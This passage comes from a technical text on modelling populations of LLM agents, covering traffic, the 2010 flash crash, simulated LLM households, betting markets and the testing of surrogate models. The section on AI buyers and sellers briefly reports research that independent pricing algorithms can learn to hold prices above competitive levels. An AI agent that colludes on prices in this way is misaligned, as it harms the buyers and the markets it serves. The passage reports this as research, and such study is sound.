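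This swing alone gives a standard deviation of 10 minutes, compared with the 13 observed. For people, whose numbers vary only by chance in this model, the equation gives 3.8 minutes, compared with the 3.6 observed. These results check the model's consistency rather than its ability to forecast, because its probabilities were fitted to the same experiments. The model implies that with 100 times as many travellers (1,600) and 100 times the road capacity, random variation would shrink to a tenth of its relative size, while GPT-4o's swing would still involve the same share of travellers.

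The information that travellers receive may be the easiest thing to change. One GPT-4o agent chose the road with the slightly worse running average because it had taken 6 minutes the day before and the other had taken 38, so all 16 agents must have picked the same road that day. Itkin's surrogates respond to the running average. If they all see both roads' times and give the latest day a weight w, his fitted rule implies that a small gap between the remembered times changes by a factor of 1 − 7.4w each day. The gap shrinks towards zero if w is below 0.27. Above that, it grows and switches sign each day. A navigation service could therefore prevent the swings by showing longer averages, though travellers would then react more slowly to a road closure.

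Not all LLM travellers oscillate. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) simulated 40 agents for 20 days. They all took the same road on the first day, then quickly settled at equilibrium. Wang and colleagues also tested a network with 1,700 travellers, in which one LLM agent decided for each group of 20. Average travel time fell with every LLM, and by day 100 GPT-4o agents had almost stopped switching. One possible reason is that these agents learned from their own routes, so their memories differed and they were less likely to move together.

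Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, use a method designed to prevent oscillation. One LLM agent represents each group of similar travellers, and its probability of choosing each route stands for the share of the group that takes it. Each day the LLM chooses which routes to use more often, and a fixed formula raises their probabilities by a step that shrinks over time, much like the damping used to solve mean-field games. On three networks the shares stayed stable and came close to equilibrium, while populations whose LLMs made the whole decision remained unstable. The method is useful for finding an equilibrium with little computation, but the shrinking steps force the shares to settle, so a modeller cannot use it to test whether the shares would settle among real LLM travellers.

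### Estimating a macro variable from a sample

An operator who cannot observe every agent can estimate a macro variable from a few. If she picks n agents at random from a complete list and a share p of them use some option, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a sample of 1,000 agents and a share near one half, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate will be within about 3 points of the true share 95% of the time. The size of the population hardly affects the accuracy, so the same sample is almost as accurate for a million agents as for 100,000.

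Random sampling works even if the agents copy one another or run on the same LLM, because the random selection makes the draws independent. However, it estimates only the share of agents that hold an opinion now, and similar agents may all switch to another opinion soon afterwards.

Correlation reduces precision when a modeller samples agents in clusters, which is often the only practical way when the agents have many owners. Suppose 50 owners each report on 20 of their agents, and the choices of agents with the same owner have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of agents, each owner's 20 reports count as about 3 independent ones. The 1,000 reports are then equivalent to only about 150 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to 8. If all owners have the same number of agents, one report from each of 1,000 owners would bring the margin back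 to 3 points.

Often there is no complete list of agents, so the operator has to find them by following links from one to the next. This method reaches well-connected agents too often. If 10% of agents have 50 contacts and the rest have 5, a long random walk spends 53% of its steps on the well-connected ones. If 80% of the well-connected agents use an option and 20% of the others do, the true share is 26%, but the estimate from the walk is 52%. The operator can correct this by weighting each visited agent by one divided by its number of contacts.

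She also needs to sample often enough. If she counted the GPT-4o travellers on road 1 every second day, she might find about 13 each time and conclude that traffic was steady.

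## Applying the models to economies of AI agents

Agents in an economy affect one another mainly through prices, which change as the agents trade. Software agents have done much of the trading in financial markets for years, and the flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how such a population can behave under strain. The crash started in the market for E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of that day and the three days before. Their records identify the buying and selling accounts in each trade, and they sorted these accounts into six types.

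### Six types of trader in a crash

The sorting uses only how much an account trades and its net position, which is the number of contracts it has bought minus the number it has sold. High-frequency traders and market makers trade all day but hold small positions. On average over the three earlier days, their position at the close was at most 5% of the contracts they had traded, and it stayed near that level during the day. The 16 most active of these accounts count as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Fundamental buyers and sellers end the day with a position of at least 15% of the contracts they traded. Small traders trade fewer than 10 contracts a day. All other accounts are opportunistic traders, including those that exploit price differences between futures and shares.

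| Type | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

On the three calm days, in a second when the price rose by one step (about 0.025%), high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts than usual and market makers sold about 14 more than usual.

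At 2:32 pm on 6 May, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes, the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price recovered over the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in the working-paper version of *The Flash Crash*, report what the main types did during the fall:

- Fundamental sellers sold 83,599 contracts more than they bought. In the same minutes of the three earlier days, their total sales had averaged only 8,428.
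- Fundamental buyers bought 49,665 more than they sold.
- Opportunistic traders took most of the remainder, buying 31,446 more than they sold.
- High-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, then sold about 2,000 just before the pause, as the price was plunging.
- Market makers also bought a little as the price fell, and held on to it until after the pause.

The most useful number for a modeller may be the largest position the intermediaries were willing to hold. Over the four days, high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never held more than 1,500. A modeller who had measured these limits on the calm days would have known that the two groups could not absorb an order for 75,000 contracts.

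Treating each type as a single agent would also hide the trading within it, so a model of this market has to track volume as well as positions. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, while their combined position changed by only about 200. A model that records only each group's position would leave out nearly all this trading. This volume mattered because the fund's program set its pace at 9% of the market's volume in the previous minute, so every 10,000 contracts that other traders traded among themselves allowed it to sell another 900.

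The grouping is less useful for forecasting than it looks. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the high-frequency traders and market makers from their trading in the days before the crash, so these accounts' behaviour on 6 May is a fair test of the grouping. But fundamental sellers are defined as the accounts that had sold heavily by the end of that day, so nobody could have identified them that morning.

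A response measured on calm days also may not hold in a crisis. As prices fell, the link between price changes and purchases changed for market makers, but not detectably for high-frequency traders. Even for high-frequency traders, the fitted rule explained only about 2% of the second-to-second variation in purchases, and it changed during the recovery. Traders can also make a crash worse without changing their behaviour. The working paper argues that high-frequency traders normally take the last few contracts on offer at a price just before it moves, which does little harm on a quiet day but speeds up a fall when sellers already outnumber buyers.

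### An economy of LLM households

Researchers can observe details of a simulated economy that market records don't show. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated 20 years of an economy with 100 households run by GPT-3.5. Each month, a household receives a prompt with its job offer, wage, savings, taxes, prices and interest rate. It replies with a probability of working that month and the share of its money it wants to spend. Every three months, it also writes a reflection on the state of the economy, which later prompts include.

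Fixed equations do the rest. Each working household produces 168 units of a single good, one for each hour. If D is the amount that households want to buy and G the amount in stock, the imbalance is

φ = (D − G) / max(D, G).

The price then changes by a random amount between zero and 10% of φ, and wages by up to 5% of φ. For example, if households want 12,000 units and 10,000 are in stock, φ is 1/6, so the price rises by up to 1.7% and wages by up to 0.8%. The government shares out its tax revenue equally, and a bank adjusts the interest rate once a year. The simulation has no firms that make decisions.

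Li and colleagues checked whether this economy reproduces two patterns seen in real ones. Okun's law is the tendency of output to grow more slowly when unemployment rises. In EconAgent, the correlation between the two was −0.918. The Phillips curve is the tendency of wages to rise more slowly in years of high unemployment, and EconAgent's correlation was −0.619. Earlier models with hand-written household rules produced a positive correlation for the Phillips curve instead of a negative one when Li and colleagues ran them in the same economy.

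They also tested an intervention by adding a sentence announcing a national emergency because of COVID-19 to the prompts from March 2020 onwards. Simulated unemployment surged, as it did in reality. This is weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of a shock, because GPT-3.5's training data very probably included reports of the real surge.

### What random households already reproduce

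In his own reconstruction of EconAgent, Itkin replaced the households' work decisions with coin tosses to see which of these patterns random behaviour alone would reproduce. The correlation for Okun's law was −0.998, stronger than with GPT-3.5.

The reason is that output in this economy depends only on how many households work. If unemployment goes from u to u′, output grows by

−(u′ − u) / (1 − u).

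A rise in unemployment from 5% to 6% thus reduces output by 1.05%, regardless of how the households make decisions. Okun's law is an accounting identity here, so we learn nothing about LLMs from it. The correlation with GPT-3.5 is probably weaker only because Li and colleagues measure the percentage change in the unemployment rate. A one-point increase is a 20% rise from 5% but a 10% rise from 10%, although output falls by almost the same amount. With coin tosses, unemployment stays near 50%, so there is almost no distortion.

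The Phillips curve does depend on behaviour. The equations alone push the other way, since fewer workers produce fewer goods, and a shortage raises wages. Itkin found that a single response can overcome this, namely households becoming more willing to work when prices are rising. Unemployment is then low in the years when wages rise fastest. He compared it with two other candidates, looking for the most negative correlation that each could produce:

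| Response | Strongest Phillips correlation |
|---|---|
| Work more when prices rise | −0.80 |
| Change spending against the business cycle | about −0.43 |
| Let work depend on past employment | +0.40 |

Only the first can reach the published correlation of −0.619. To test it further, Itkin wrote a rule for households that respond in this way and fitted his usual twelve-parameter surrogate to their decisions. Although the fit used only individual decisions, the simulated economy had a correlation of −0.569 ± 0.138. When he repeated this with households that lacked the response, the Phillips curve disappeared.

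Li and colleagues explain their result differently. They found that households spend a smaller share of their money when unemployment is high, and one household, asked to explain its choices, mentioned caution about falling income. Itkin's comparison makes caution unlikely to be the full explanation, but it may not rule it out, because he tested spending that moves against the business cycle, while the households Li and colleagues describe cut back in bad times, so their spending moves with the cycle.

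The correlation also depends on the number of households. In Itkin's simulations with the hand-written rule, it strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, because random variation obscures the relationship more in a small population. If each household is out of work 5% of the time, chance alone moves the annual unemployment rate by about 1.4 percentage points with 20 households and 0.6 with 100. A modeller who matches −0.619 with 100 households should therefore not expect the same value with a million.

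### Reasoning or wording

Itkin then repeated the exercise with decisions from a real LLM, DeepSeek. He varied two features of the prompt separately: whether it asked the LLM to reason before answering, and whether it described inflation in plain or dramatic language. The inflation figures were the same in all four versions. He fitted surrogates to each set of decisions and ran 24 simulations of 100 households:

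| | Plain wording | Dramatic wording |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | −0.43 ± 0.18 | +0.04 ± 0.21 |
| Reasoning | −0.73 ± 0.10 | −0.66 ± 0.12 |

Reasoning made the Phillips curve much stronger with either wording. When the LLM reasoned, the wording made little difference, but without reasoning, dramatic wording removed the curve. An operator who switches off reasoning to save money could therefore change how an economy of agents responds to inflation and make it more sensitive to the wording of a news feed.

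The exact correlation also depends on the LLM. With reasoning, related LLMs gave −0.78 and −0.84. *Shachi* (2025), which presents a software framework for such simulations, reran EconAgent with several LLMs, and the resulting economies also differed. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a coarse-grained model to predict the sign of the Phillips curve than its strength, unless the model is meant for one particular LLM and prompt.

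### The same traders in a different market

Agents' behaviour may still not determine how prices move. In the TwinMarket simulation, GPT-4o investors with beliefs, goals and a social feed produced frequent extreme returns, as real markets do. Itkin's simpler surrogates did so only when he made each trade move the price more.

He measured this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. It was about zero when trades had a moderate effect on the price, and rose above 7 when the same traders' trades had a larger effect.

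A simplified example shows how the price mechanism can have so much influence even when the traders' rule stays the same. Suppose that after a 1% rise, trend-following agents buy enough to push the price up by another 0.5%. That leads to a further rise of 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If each trade moves the price 1.8 times as much, the first response is 0.9% and the total is 10%. If each trade moves the price more than twice as much as in the first case, each rise is larger than the one before.

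In a real market, a trade's effect on the price varies with the number of waiting orders. When trading paused during the flash crash, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. A sale of 1,000 contracts would have used up about 1% of the waiting buy orders in the morning and nearly all of them at the pause. A model with a fixed price effect, measured in the morning, would have badly underestimated the fall. The modeller should therefore include the number of waiting orders as a macro variable and let the price effect depend on it.

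### What agents know and what they earn

The agents in Qian's *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) differ in what they know, whereas the households and traders described so far differ in money and habits. The agents all run on Claude Opus 4.8 and bet on three coin tosses, which have eight possible outcomes. Each agent receives a signal, such as the result of the first toss, and states a probability for each outcome. All bets go into a pool, and the agents that bet on the actual outcome share the pool in proportion to their bets.

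Suppose one agent knows the first toss and bets a quarter of its wealth on each of the four outcomes still possible. Another agent knows nothing and bets an eighth on each of the eight outcomes. If they start with equal wealth, the average bet on the true outcome is 3/16. In the first round, the informed agent's wealth is multiplied by (1/4)/(3/16), or 4/3, and the other's by 2/3. The ratio of the informed agent's wealth to the other's doubles every round.

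In general, if agent a puts a share bₐ(x) of its wealth on the true outcome x, and B(x) is the share of the whole pool on it, its wealth grows by a factor of bₐ(x)/B(x). The logarithm of this factor is ln bₐ(x) − ln B(x). When one compares two agents, B cancels, and what remains on average is the difference in their information:

Gₐ − G_b = Iₐ − I_b.

Here G is an agent's average logarithmic growth per round, and I measures how far its stated probabilities move, on average, from the even odds it would have without a signal. Both are measured in nats. Knowing the result of one coin toss is worth ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which corresponds to the doubling in the example.

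Qian calculated both sides of the equation from the agents' stated probabilities for four arrangements of signals. The largest discrepancy between any two agents was 0.046 nats, just within the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set beforehand. The equation is a mathematical identity for agents whose probabilities are exactly right, so the experiment mainly shows that Opus 4.8 is about as well informed as its stated confidence implies. An overconfident model would earn less than its confidence suggests. Even a discrepancy of 0.046 nats, if repeated every round, would change the ratio of two agents' wealth about sixfold over 40 rounds.

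### Adding up information

If information determines relative earnings, it is tempting to treat a group as one agent whose information is the sum of its members'. This works only for some combinations of signals. The figures below, in nats, are for agents that interpret their signals perfectly:

| What two agents see | Sum of separate information | Joint information |
|---|---|---|
| The same toss | 1.39 | 0.69 |
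| Two different tosses | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Tosses 1 and 2; tosses 2 and 3 | 2.77 | 2.08 |
| A random coin; whether that coin matches the answer | 0 | 0.69 |

In the last case, the agents bet on a single toss. The first agent sees an unrelated coin, and the second learns only whether that coin matches the toss. Neither signal is useful by itself, but together they reveal the result of the toss. When Qian showed both signals to one Opus 4.8 agent, it worked this out, and its probabilities were worth 0.621 nats, 90% of the maximum.

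A market benefits from such a combination only if the agents talk to each other. If they bet separately, each spreads its money evenly, and the odds are uninformative. Multiplying their stated probabilities does not help either. A modeller who represents these two agents as one well-informed trader therefore assumes that they share their signals.

Qian found that multiplying the separate probabilities could give a result that differed by up to 0.466 nats from what an agent with all the signals achieved, even when the signals were independent given the outcome, which should make multiplying safe. Opus 4.8 does not always draw the same conclusions from signals it sees together as from the same signals seen separately. The safest way to find out what a group knows is to give one agent all the group's signals and measure the result.

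### Whom a market average represents

Qian also ran a live market in which agents placed real bets for 40 rounds and kept their winnings. Three agents observed the same toss, one perfectly (0.693 nats of information), one with a 10% chance of error (0.368 nats) and one with a 25% chance (0.131 nats). In all five runs, the best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth. The agent with the 10% error rate finished ahead of the one with the 25% rate in four runs, and they tied at zero in the fifth.

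The equation predicts this concentration. The best agent's lead over the second is a modest 0.325 nats per round, but it compounds because the agents keep reinvesting their winnings. The ratio of their wealth should grow by 38% a round and reach about 440,000 after 40 rounds.

As wealth concentrates, the market average represents fewer and fewer agents. Suppose the toss is heads and all three agents observe it correctly. They give heads probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.75, so with equal wealth the market's probability is 0.88. Once the best-informed agent has nearly all the money, the market's probability is almost 1. The effective number of agents, calculated from the sum of squared wealth shares, has fallen from three to about one. A modeller can then ignore the two poorer agents when predicting the odds, but she can no longer use the odds to predict how most agents would respond to a new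 rule.

In an economy where owners regularly top up their agents' accounts, the poorer agents would keep some influence. Qian's market had no new money, new entrants or fees, and the agents had little reason to hide what they knew.

Equal information did not guarantee equal wealth either. In a second market, two agents saw the same toss and should have ended up equally rich. They did in two runs, but in two others one finished well ahead, and the fifth run could not be scored because no agent had bet on the actual outcome. Agents often bet everything they had, so one unlucky variation in an agent's answer could permanently leave it with nothing. A modeller can group such agents to predict their average growth, but would need to simulate this random variation to predict how unequal they become.

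In the first attempt, Qian's program could parse only 36% of the agents' replies in the market and replaced the rest with even bets. Those bets alone determined which agents got rich. Qian noticed the fault, changed the reply format and repeated the market runs.

### Models of AI buyers and sellers

Agents that shop for people may also misjudge what their owners want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of harm from this. The first is that owners get the wrong goods at given prices. The second is that, if enough agents make mistakes, prices stop reflecting what people want. The second harm does not arise if the market is so large that no buyer noticeably affects the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero.

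Errors may not average zero even when agents are equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose that 60% of owners prefer product A to product B, and every agent independently picks the wrong product 10% of the time. A's share of purchases is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. Because more owners prefer A, it loses 6% of all purchases to errors and gains only 4%. The 2-point difference is an error floor, since it remains however many buyers there are. The modeller can correct for it if she has measured how often agents err.

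Correlated mistakes are harder to correct, and Hadfield and Koh note that they may arise when firms use copies of the same agent. If all copies misread A's product description in the same way, A could lose most of its buyers at once. A model of AI demand must therefore include the market share of each underlying LLM.

Among sellers, counting the owners may not be enough to tell how many are actually competing. Hadfield and Koh describe evidence from laboratories and real markets that independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Some research suggests this happens because the algorithms stop exploring too early and never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Ten sellers could then charge nearly as much as a single seller would. A modeller who assumes competition would predict prices that are too low, so she needs to observe how the agents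 respond to one another's prices, and to check again after retraining.

The number of firms can also change. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh that the chapter discusses, firms can merge or split, and a fall in coordination costs suddenly turns an economy of many specialised firms into one of a few large firms that operate in many industries. If AI agents reduce these costs, a coarse-grained model with a fixed list of firms would not capture the change.

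Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. Suppose 1,000 buyers each used to ask three of 100 sellers for a quote, so that a seller received 30 requests on average. If the buyers' agents ask every seller, each seller receives 1,000 requests, although buyers want no more goods than before. A model of this market has to include how many requests sellers can handle, and it should use the prices buyers pay, which may differ from advertised prices.

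Much of the data for such models does not exist yet. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents will need registered identities, perhaps linked to a legally responsible person or company, and records of past conduct. They propose these mainly so that courts and trading partners can hold someone responsible. A reliable register of owners would also let modellers tell whether a thousand selling agents belong to many businesses or to a single one.

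## Checking a model before relying on it

Matching the data used to build it is the easiest test for a model. A modeller should next use it to predict cases outside that data, starting with similar cases and moving towards the changes she wants to make. A sensible order is to predict withheld runs, vary the number of agents, change the network, replace the underlying AI model, and finally compare the predicted and actual effects of interventions. The later tests usually cost more, so if the model fails early, she can repair it before running them.

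Before testing a model, a modeler should write down how large an error she will accept. Qian published acceptance limits for each experiment before running it, in a public record that shows the order of events, so readers can see that Qian did not change the limits to fit the results.

### Withheld runs and the growth of errors

The modeller should hold out whole runs for testing, because single time steps are too easy to predict. If the share of agents using a file format moves by about 1 percentage point per round, a rule that always predicts "no change" is off by only about 1 point per round, even though it contains no information about where the share is heading. The modeller should also run the micro model several times with the same settings. If the final share varies between those runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model that predicts a single number will have a typical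 error of at least about 3 points on new runs.

A simple formula limits how far one-step errors can build up over a whole run. Let dₜ be the model's error after t steps, e the largest error it makes in any one step, and L the largest factor by which the reduced dynamics stretch a difference in one step. Each step stretches the existing error and adds a new one:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ L · dₜ + e.

If the model starts with no error, its error after T steps is at most

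e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or eT if L is exactly 1. Itkin uses this bound to decide when a small one-step error is good evidence for a whole forecast. For e = 0.01, it gives:

| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |

With e = 0.01 and L = 0.8, the error stays under 0.05 however long the run is. With L = 1.2, the bound reaches about 1.9 after 20 steps, which is useless because a share can only lie between 0 and 1. A better fit extends the forecast only a little when L = 1.2. A modeller who can accept an error of 0.1 can forecast 6 steps ahead with e = 0.01, 8 steps with e = 0.005, and 16 steps with e = 0.001.

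The bound describes the worst case, in which all errors push in the same direction and every step stretches differences as much as possible. In practice, L depends on the population's state. For example, if all agents update at once and one opinion's lead m becomes tanh(2m), a small difference in m doubles at each step near an even split but shrinks to a sixth near the settled lead of about 0.96. The model can therefore be unreliable before a majority forms and very accurate afterwards. The modeller can measure how differences grow or shrink by starting the reduced model from two nearby states and tracking the gap between them.

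### Changing the size, the network and the AI model

When the modeller varies the number of agents, N, she learns whether her error comes from chance or from an error floor. She needs a wide range of sizes to tell these apart. Suppose chance contributes an error of 0.5/√N and the floor is 0.02, so that the typical total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Agents | Typical error |
|---|---|
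| 25 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 |

Between 25 and 100 agents, the error falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 expected from chance alone. Between 100 and 10,000 agents, it falls by a factor of only 2.6 rather than the 10 expected from chance, which makes the floor obvious. Itkin likewise warns that trends in small populations can agree with a theory by accident.

Trying the testing method on a system with a known answer also helps. Itkin did this with the Minority Game, in which players gain by choosing the less popular of two options. His analysis recovered the game's known critical point to within 13%, so he does not interpret differences below about 15%.

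Testing a model on different networks shows whether its accuracy depends on who meets whom, which a test on a fully connected population alone cannot show. In Itkin's checks on simulated epidemics, a model that tracked only the average was accurate when everyone was in contact with everyone else. It was less accurate when each individual had the same limited number of contacts. On networks with a few highly connected individuals, including a real Facebook network, it failed near the threshold at which an outbreak takes off.

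Rerunning a simulation with a different LLM separates the effects of the population's design from those of the particular LLM. Itkin repeated part of an epidemic simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which LLM residents decide each day whether to stay at home. He gave DeepSeek the original prompt and fitted a curve to 462 of its decisions. As in the original, residents stayed home more when they had symptoms or when infections rose, and the effect of infections levelled off. But the effects differed in size. The coefficient for the levelling off was −1.77, compared with −0.65 in the original.

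A provider may update an LLM while a population is running on it. An operator can keep a few hundred fixed prompts, run them on the LLM after each update, and refit her coarse-grained model if the answers have shifted.

### Why a good fit can fail under a new policy

The most demanding test is to change something and see whether the population responds as the model predicts. A model can pass every earlier test and still fail this one because agents adapt to the change (the Lucas critique).

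Suppose a fleet of purchasing agents can buy today or wait until tomorrow, and together they buy

100 − 20 × (today's price − the price they expect tomorrow).

The usual price is 10, and half of any deviation from it disappears by the next day. When the price is 12, the agents expect 11 tomorrow and buy 80 units. When it is 8, they expect 9 and buy 120. A modeller who records only prices and purchases finds that the rule 100 − 10 × (price − 10) fits perfectly. Then the seller announces that future price changes will be permanent. At a price of 12, the agents now expect 12 tomorrow, so they have no reason to wait. They buy 100 units, but the fitted rule still predicts 80.

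The coefficient of 10 combined the agents' sensitivity, 20, with the old pricing policy, under which half of each price change disappeared. More data from the same period would not have separated the two, because the policy never varied. Testing too early could also mislead. If the seller changes the policy without announcing it, the agents at first still expect a price of 11 and buy 80 units, which would seem to confirm the wrong rule.

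One remedy is to include interventions in the model's training data. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated epidemic. Each agent occupies one cell of a grid and is susceptible, infected or recovered. Infected agents can infect their neighbours, then recover, and later become susceptible again. The coarse-grained model, or surrogate, tracks only how many agents are in each state.

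Training adjusts the surrogate and, as in the test for collective agents, a translation ω(ι) of each intervention ι. It minimises

average over ι of KL(P(Y | ι) ‖ P*(Y | ω(ι))),

where Y is the path of the three totals, P its distribution in the simulator and P* its distribution in the surrogate. The average gives more weight to interventions that the modeller expects to use.

The researchers trained each surrogate in two ways. One set of runs had infection and recovery rates that stayed constant throughout. The other also included lockdowns, during which infection stopped for five steps. Strictly speaking, both sets contain interventions, as Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, an earlier version of the work, point out, because the researchers also set the rates in the runs without lockdowns. The figures below are squared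 errors on new runs, on a scale where only the comparisons matter:

| Surrogate | New runs that include lockdowns: trained without / with them | New runs without lockdowns: trained without / with them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | 22.4 / 8.2 | 4.4 / 18.4 |
| Neural network | 49.4 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 4.1 |
| Equations followed by a neural network | 18.5 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 3.6 |

When trained without lockdowns, the neural network was very accurate on ordinary runs but was the least accurate model on runs with lockdowns. Adding lockdowns to the training data cut its error on lockdown runs by a factor of 14 and only slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary runs. The same change quadrupled the plain equations' error on ordinary runs, probably because they have too few adjustable parameters to fit both cases. The combination of the network and the equations was the most accurate on both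 kinds of run.

These errors can change a decision. In the simulator, any lockdown led to fewer infections than no lockdown. The researchers trained the neural network five times without lockdown data. It never ranked "no lockdown" as the worst option, and once ranked it as the best. No surrogate trained with lockdown data ranked it best, although the plain equations failed to rank it worst in two of five attempts.

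The experiment is a limited guide to AI populations because its simulated people follow fixed rules and never adapt their expectations to a new policy. The surrogate failed simply because its training data included no runs in which the infection rate changed. If agents adapt, the training data must also cover the period after they have adapted. The test also used the same kind of lockdown as the training data, so the results do not show that the surrogate could predict the effects of a different measure, such as vaccination.

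A low average error can also hide one badly predicted intervention. Dyer and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can happen, but the limit is loose. Even for their best surrogate, it would allow the predictions for about a quarter of interventions to be as far off as the average prediction from the surrogate trained without lockdowns. Their surrogates ran only about three times faster than the simulator, though the speedup should be much larger when each simulated decision requires an LLM call.

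In their pollution experiment, Jørgensen and colleagues extended this way of training to surrogates that contain collective agents.

### Payments that switch a population

Qian tested how a population of agents responds when an operator rewards one choice and a competing reward favours others. In each run, 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. The operator wanted them at position 0 and gave a reward of γ for choosing it. The competing reward rose from zero at position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12, then fell. Agents also earned a small reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours.

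The law under test came from a mean-field model with a gradual response:

average distance from position 0 ∝ V · g/γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. The reasoning resembles that for natural selection, which can shift a population's average only if its members differ. If V stays the same, tripling the operator's payment should cut the distance to a third.

Qian used three values of each payment and eight runs per combination, 72 in all. If agents spread evenly over the positions, V would be 21.25, and Qian had decided in advance to test the law only where V was at least a quarter of that, or 5.31. It never was. The highest value in any run was 4.85 and the median was zero, so diversity had collapsed everywhere. The average distances from position 0 were:

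| Operator's payment γ | Peak reward of 3 | Peak reward of 8.4 | Peak reward of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the operator paid more than the peak reward, every agent was at position 0 in every measured round. When she paid less, the agents ended up gathered at or near the peak in nearly all runs. With a peak reward of 8.4, raising the payment from 2 to 6 hardly reduced the agents' distance from position 0, while raising it to 18 reduced that distance to zero.

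In three of the combinations where the payment was below the peak reward, one run in eight still went to position 0. Qian suggests that chance early in a run can decide the outcome. But the exception came from the same random seed, the number that sets a simulation's random choices, in all three combinations, and other seeds also led to similar positions across combinations. This suggests that something the seed fixes, such as the starting arrangement, mattered more than random variation in the LLM's replies. Modellers should therefore record how each run starts before attributing its outcome to chance.

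Qian also changed each payment by 0.5, starting from γ = 6 and g = 0.7. Raising γ did not help, while lowering g moved all eight runs to position 0. But lowering g cut the peak reward by 6, from 8.4 to 2.4, which is 12 times the change in the operator's payment. The comparison therefore does not show that removing a temptation works better than paying for good behaviour.

The results count against the assumption that this population responds gradually. They do not refute the law, because V was never high enough to test it. Qian describes the law as retired, not falsified. The evidence comes from one task and one main LLM. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model failed for other reasons. In one, the incentives were too weak to show above random variation, and in the other, the agents spread out as if they ignored the payments.

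The results do not refute mean-field models in general. A mean-field game in which each agent chooses the better-paid position would predict a switch where γ equals the peak reward. A model of biased majorities has two stable states, so it can represent both the jump and the runs that end differently under the same payments.

Qian's wider suggestion, that interventions on such populations either switch the outcome or do nothing, may not hold when agents differ. All 20 agents here faced the same payments. If the value of the competing reward were instead spread evenly from 4 to 12 across agents, with no payment for staying together, raising γ from 6 to 7 would increase the share at position 0 from 25% to 37.5%. An operator can find out which case applies by testing several payment levels, running each level both with agents that start at the target and with agents that start elsewhere. Tests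 on this scale are affordable, since all of Qian's experiments together, including the betting markets, cost $139 in LLM calls.

### Agents that keep learning

A population may never settle into any stable state. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied players who keep a score Q for each action and update it after every round:

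Q(next) = (1 − α) · Q(now) + the payoff that the action would have brought.

The number α is the share of the old score that a player forgets. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), so a player with a high β strongly favours actions with high scores. The researchers drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed.

For p players with unrelated payoffs and very many possible actions, learning settles at a single stable point only if

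α/β > 1.65 · √(p − 1),

with payoffs on a standard scale. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Larger groups thus settle only if their members forget faster or choose more randomly. Below the threshold, players with conflicting interests usually behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until long forecasts are useless. Players with shared interests tend to settle, but at one of many possible points.

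The conclusion for large groups depends on this calculation because simulations soon become impossible as players are added. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, and the researchers could simulate at most five players with four actions each. Their games also assign separate random payoffs to every combination of the players' actions. A population in which everyone responds to one average is much simpler, so the result does not mean that every large population is chaotic.

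In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2023) studied agents that play separate two-player games with each of their contacts. They found that stability depends on the number of contacts per agent, not on the size of the population. In one test, 50 agents played a version of rock-paper-scissors. When arranged in a ring, with two contacts each, they settled with an exploration rate (a measure of how randomly agents choose) of about 0.3. When every agent played every other, the rate had to be much higher for them to settle.

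Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, give a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium to which learning converges, if every link has the same two-player game:

exploration rate > δ · ρ.

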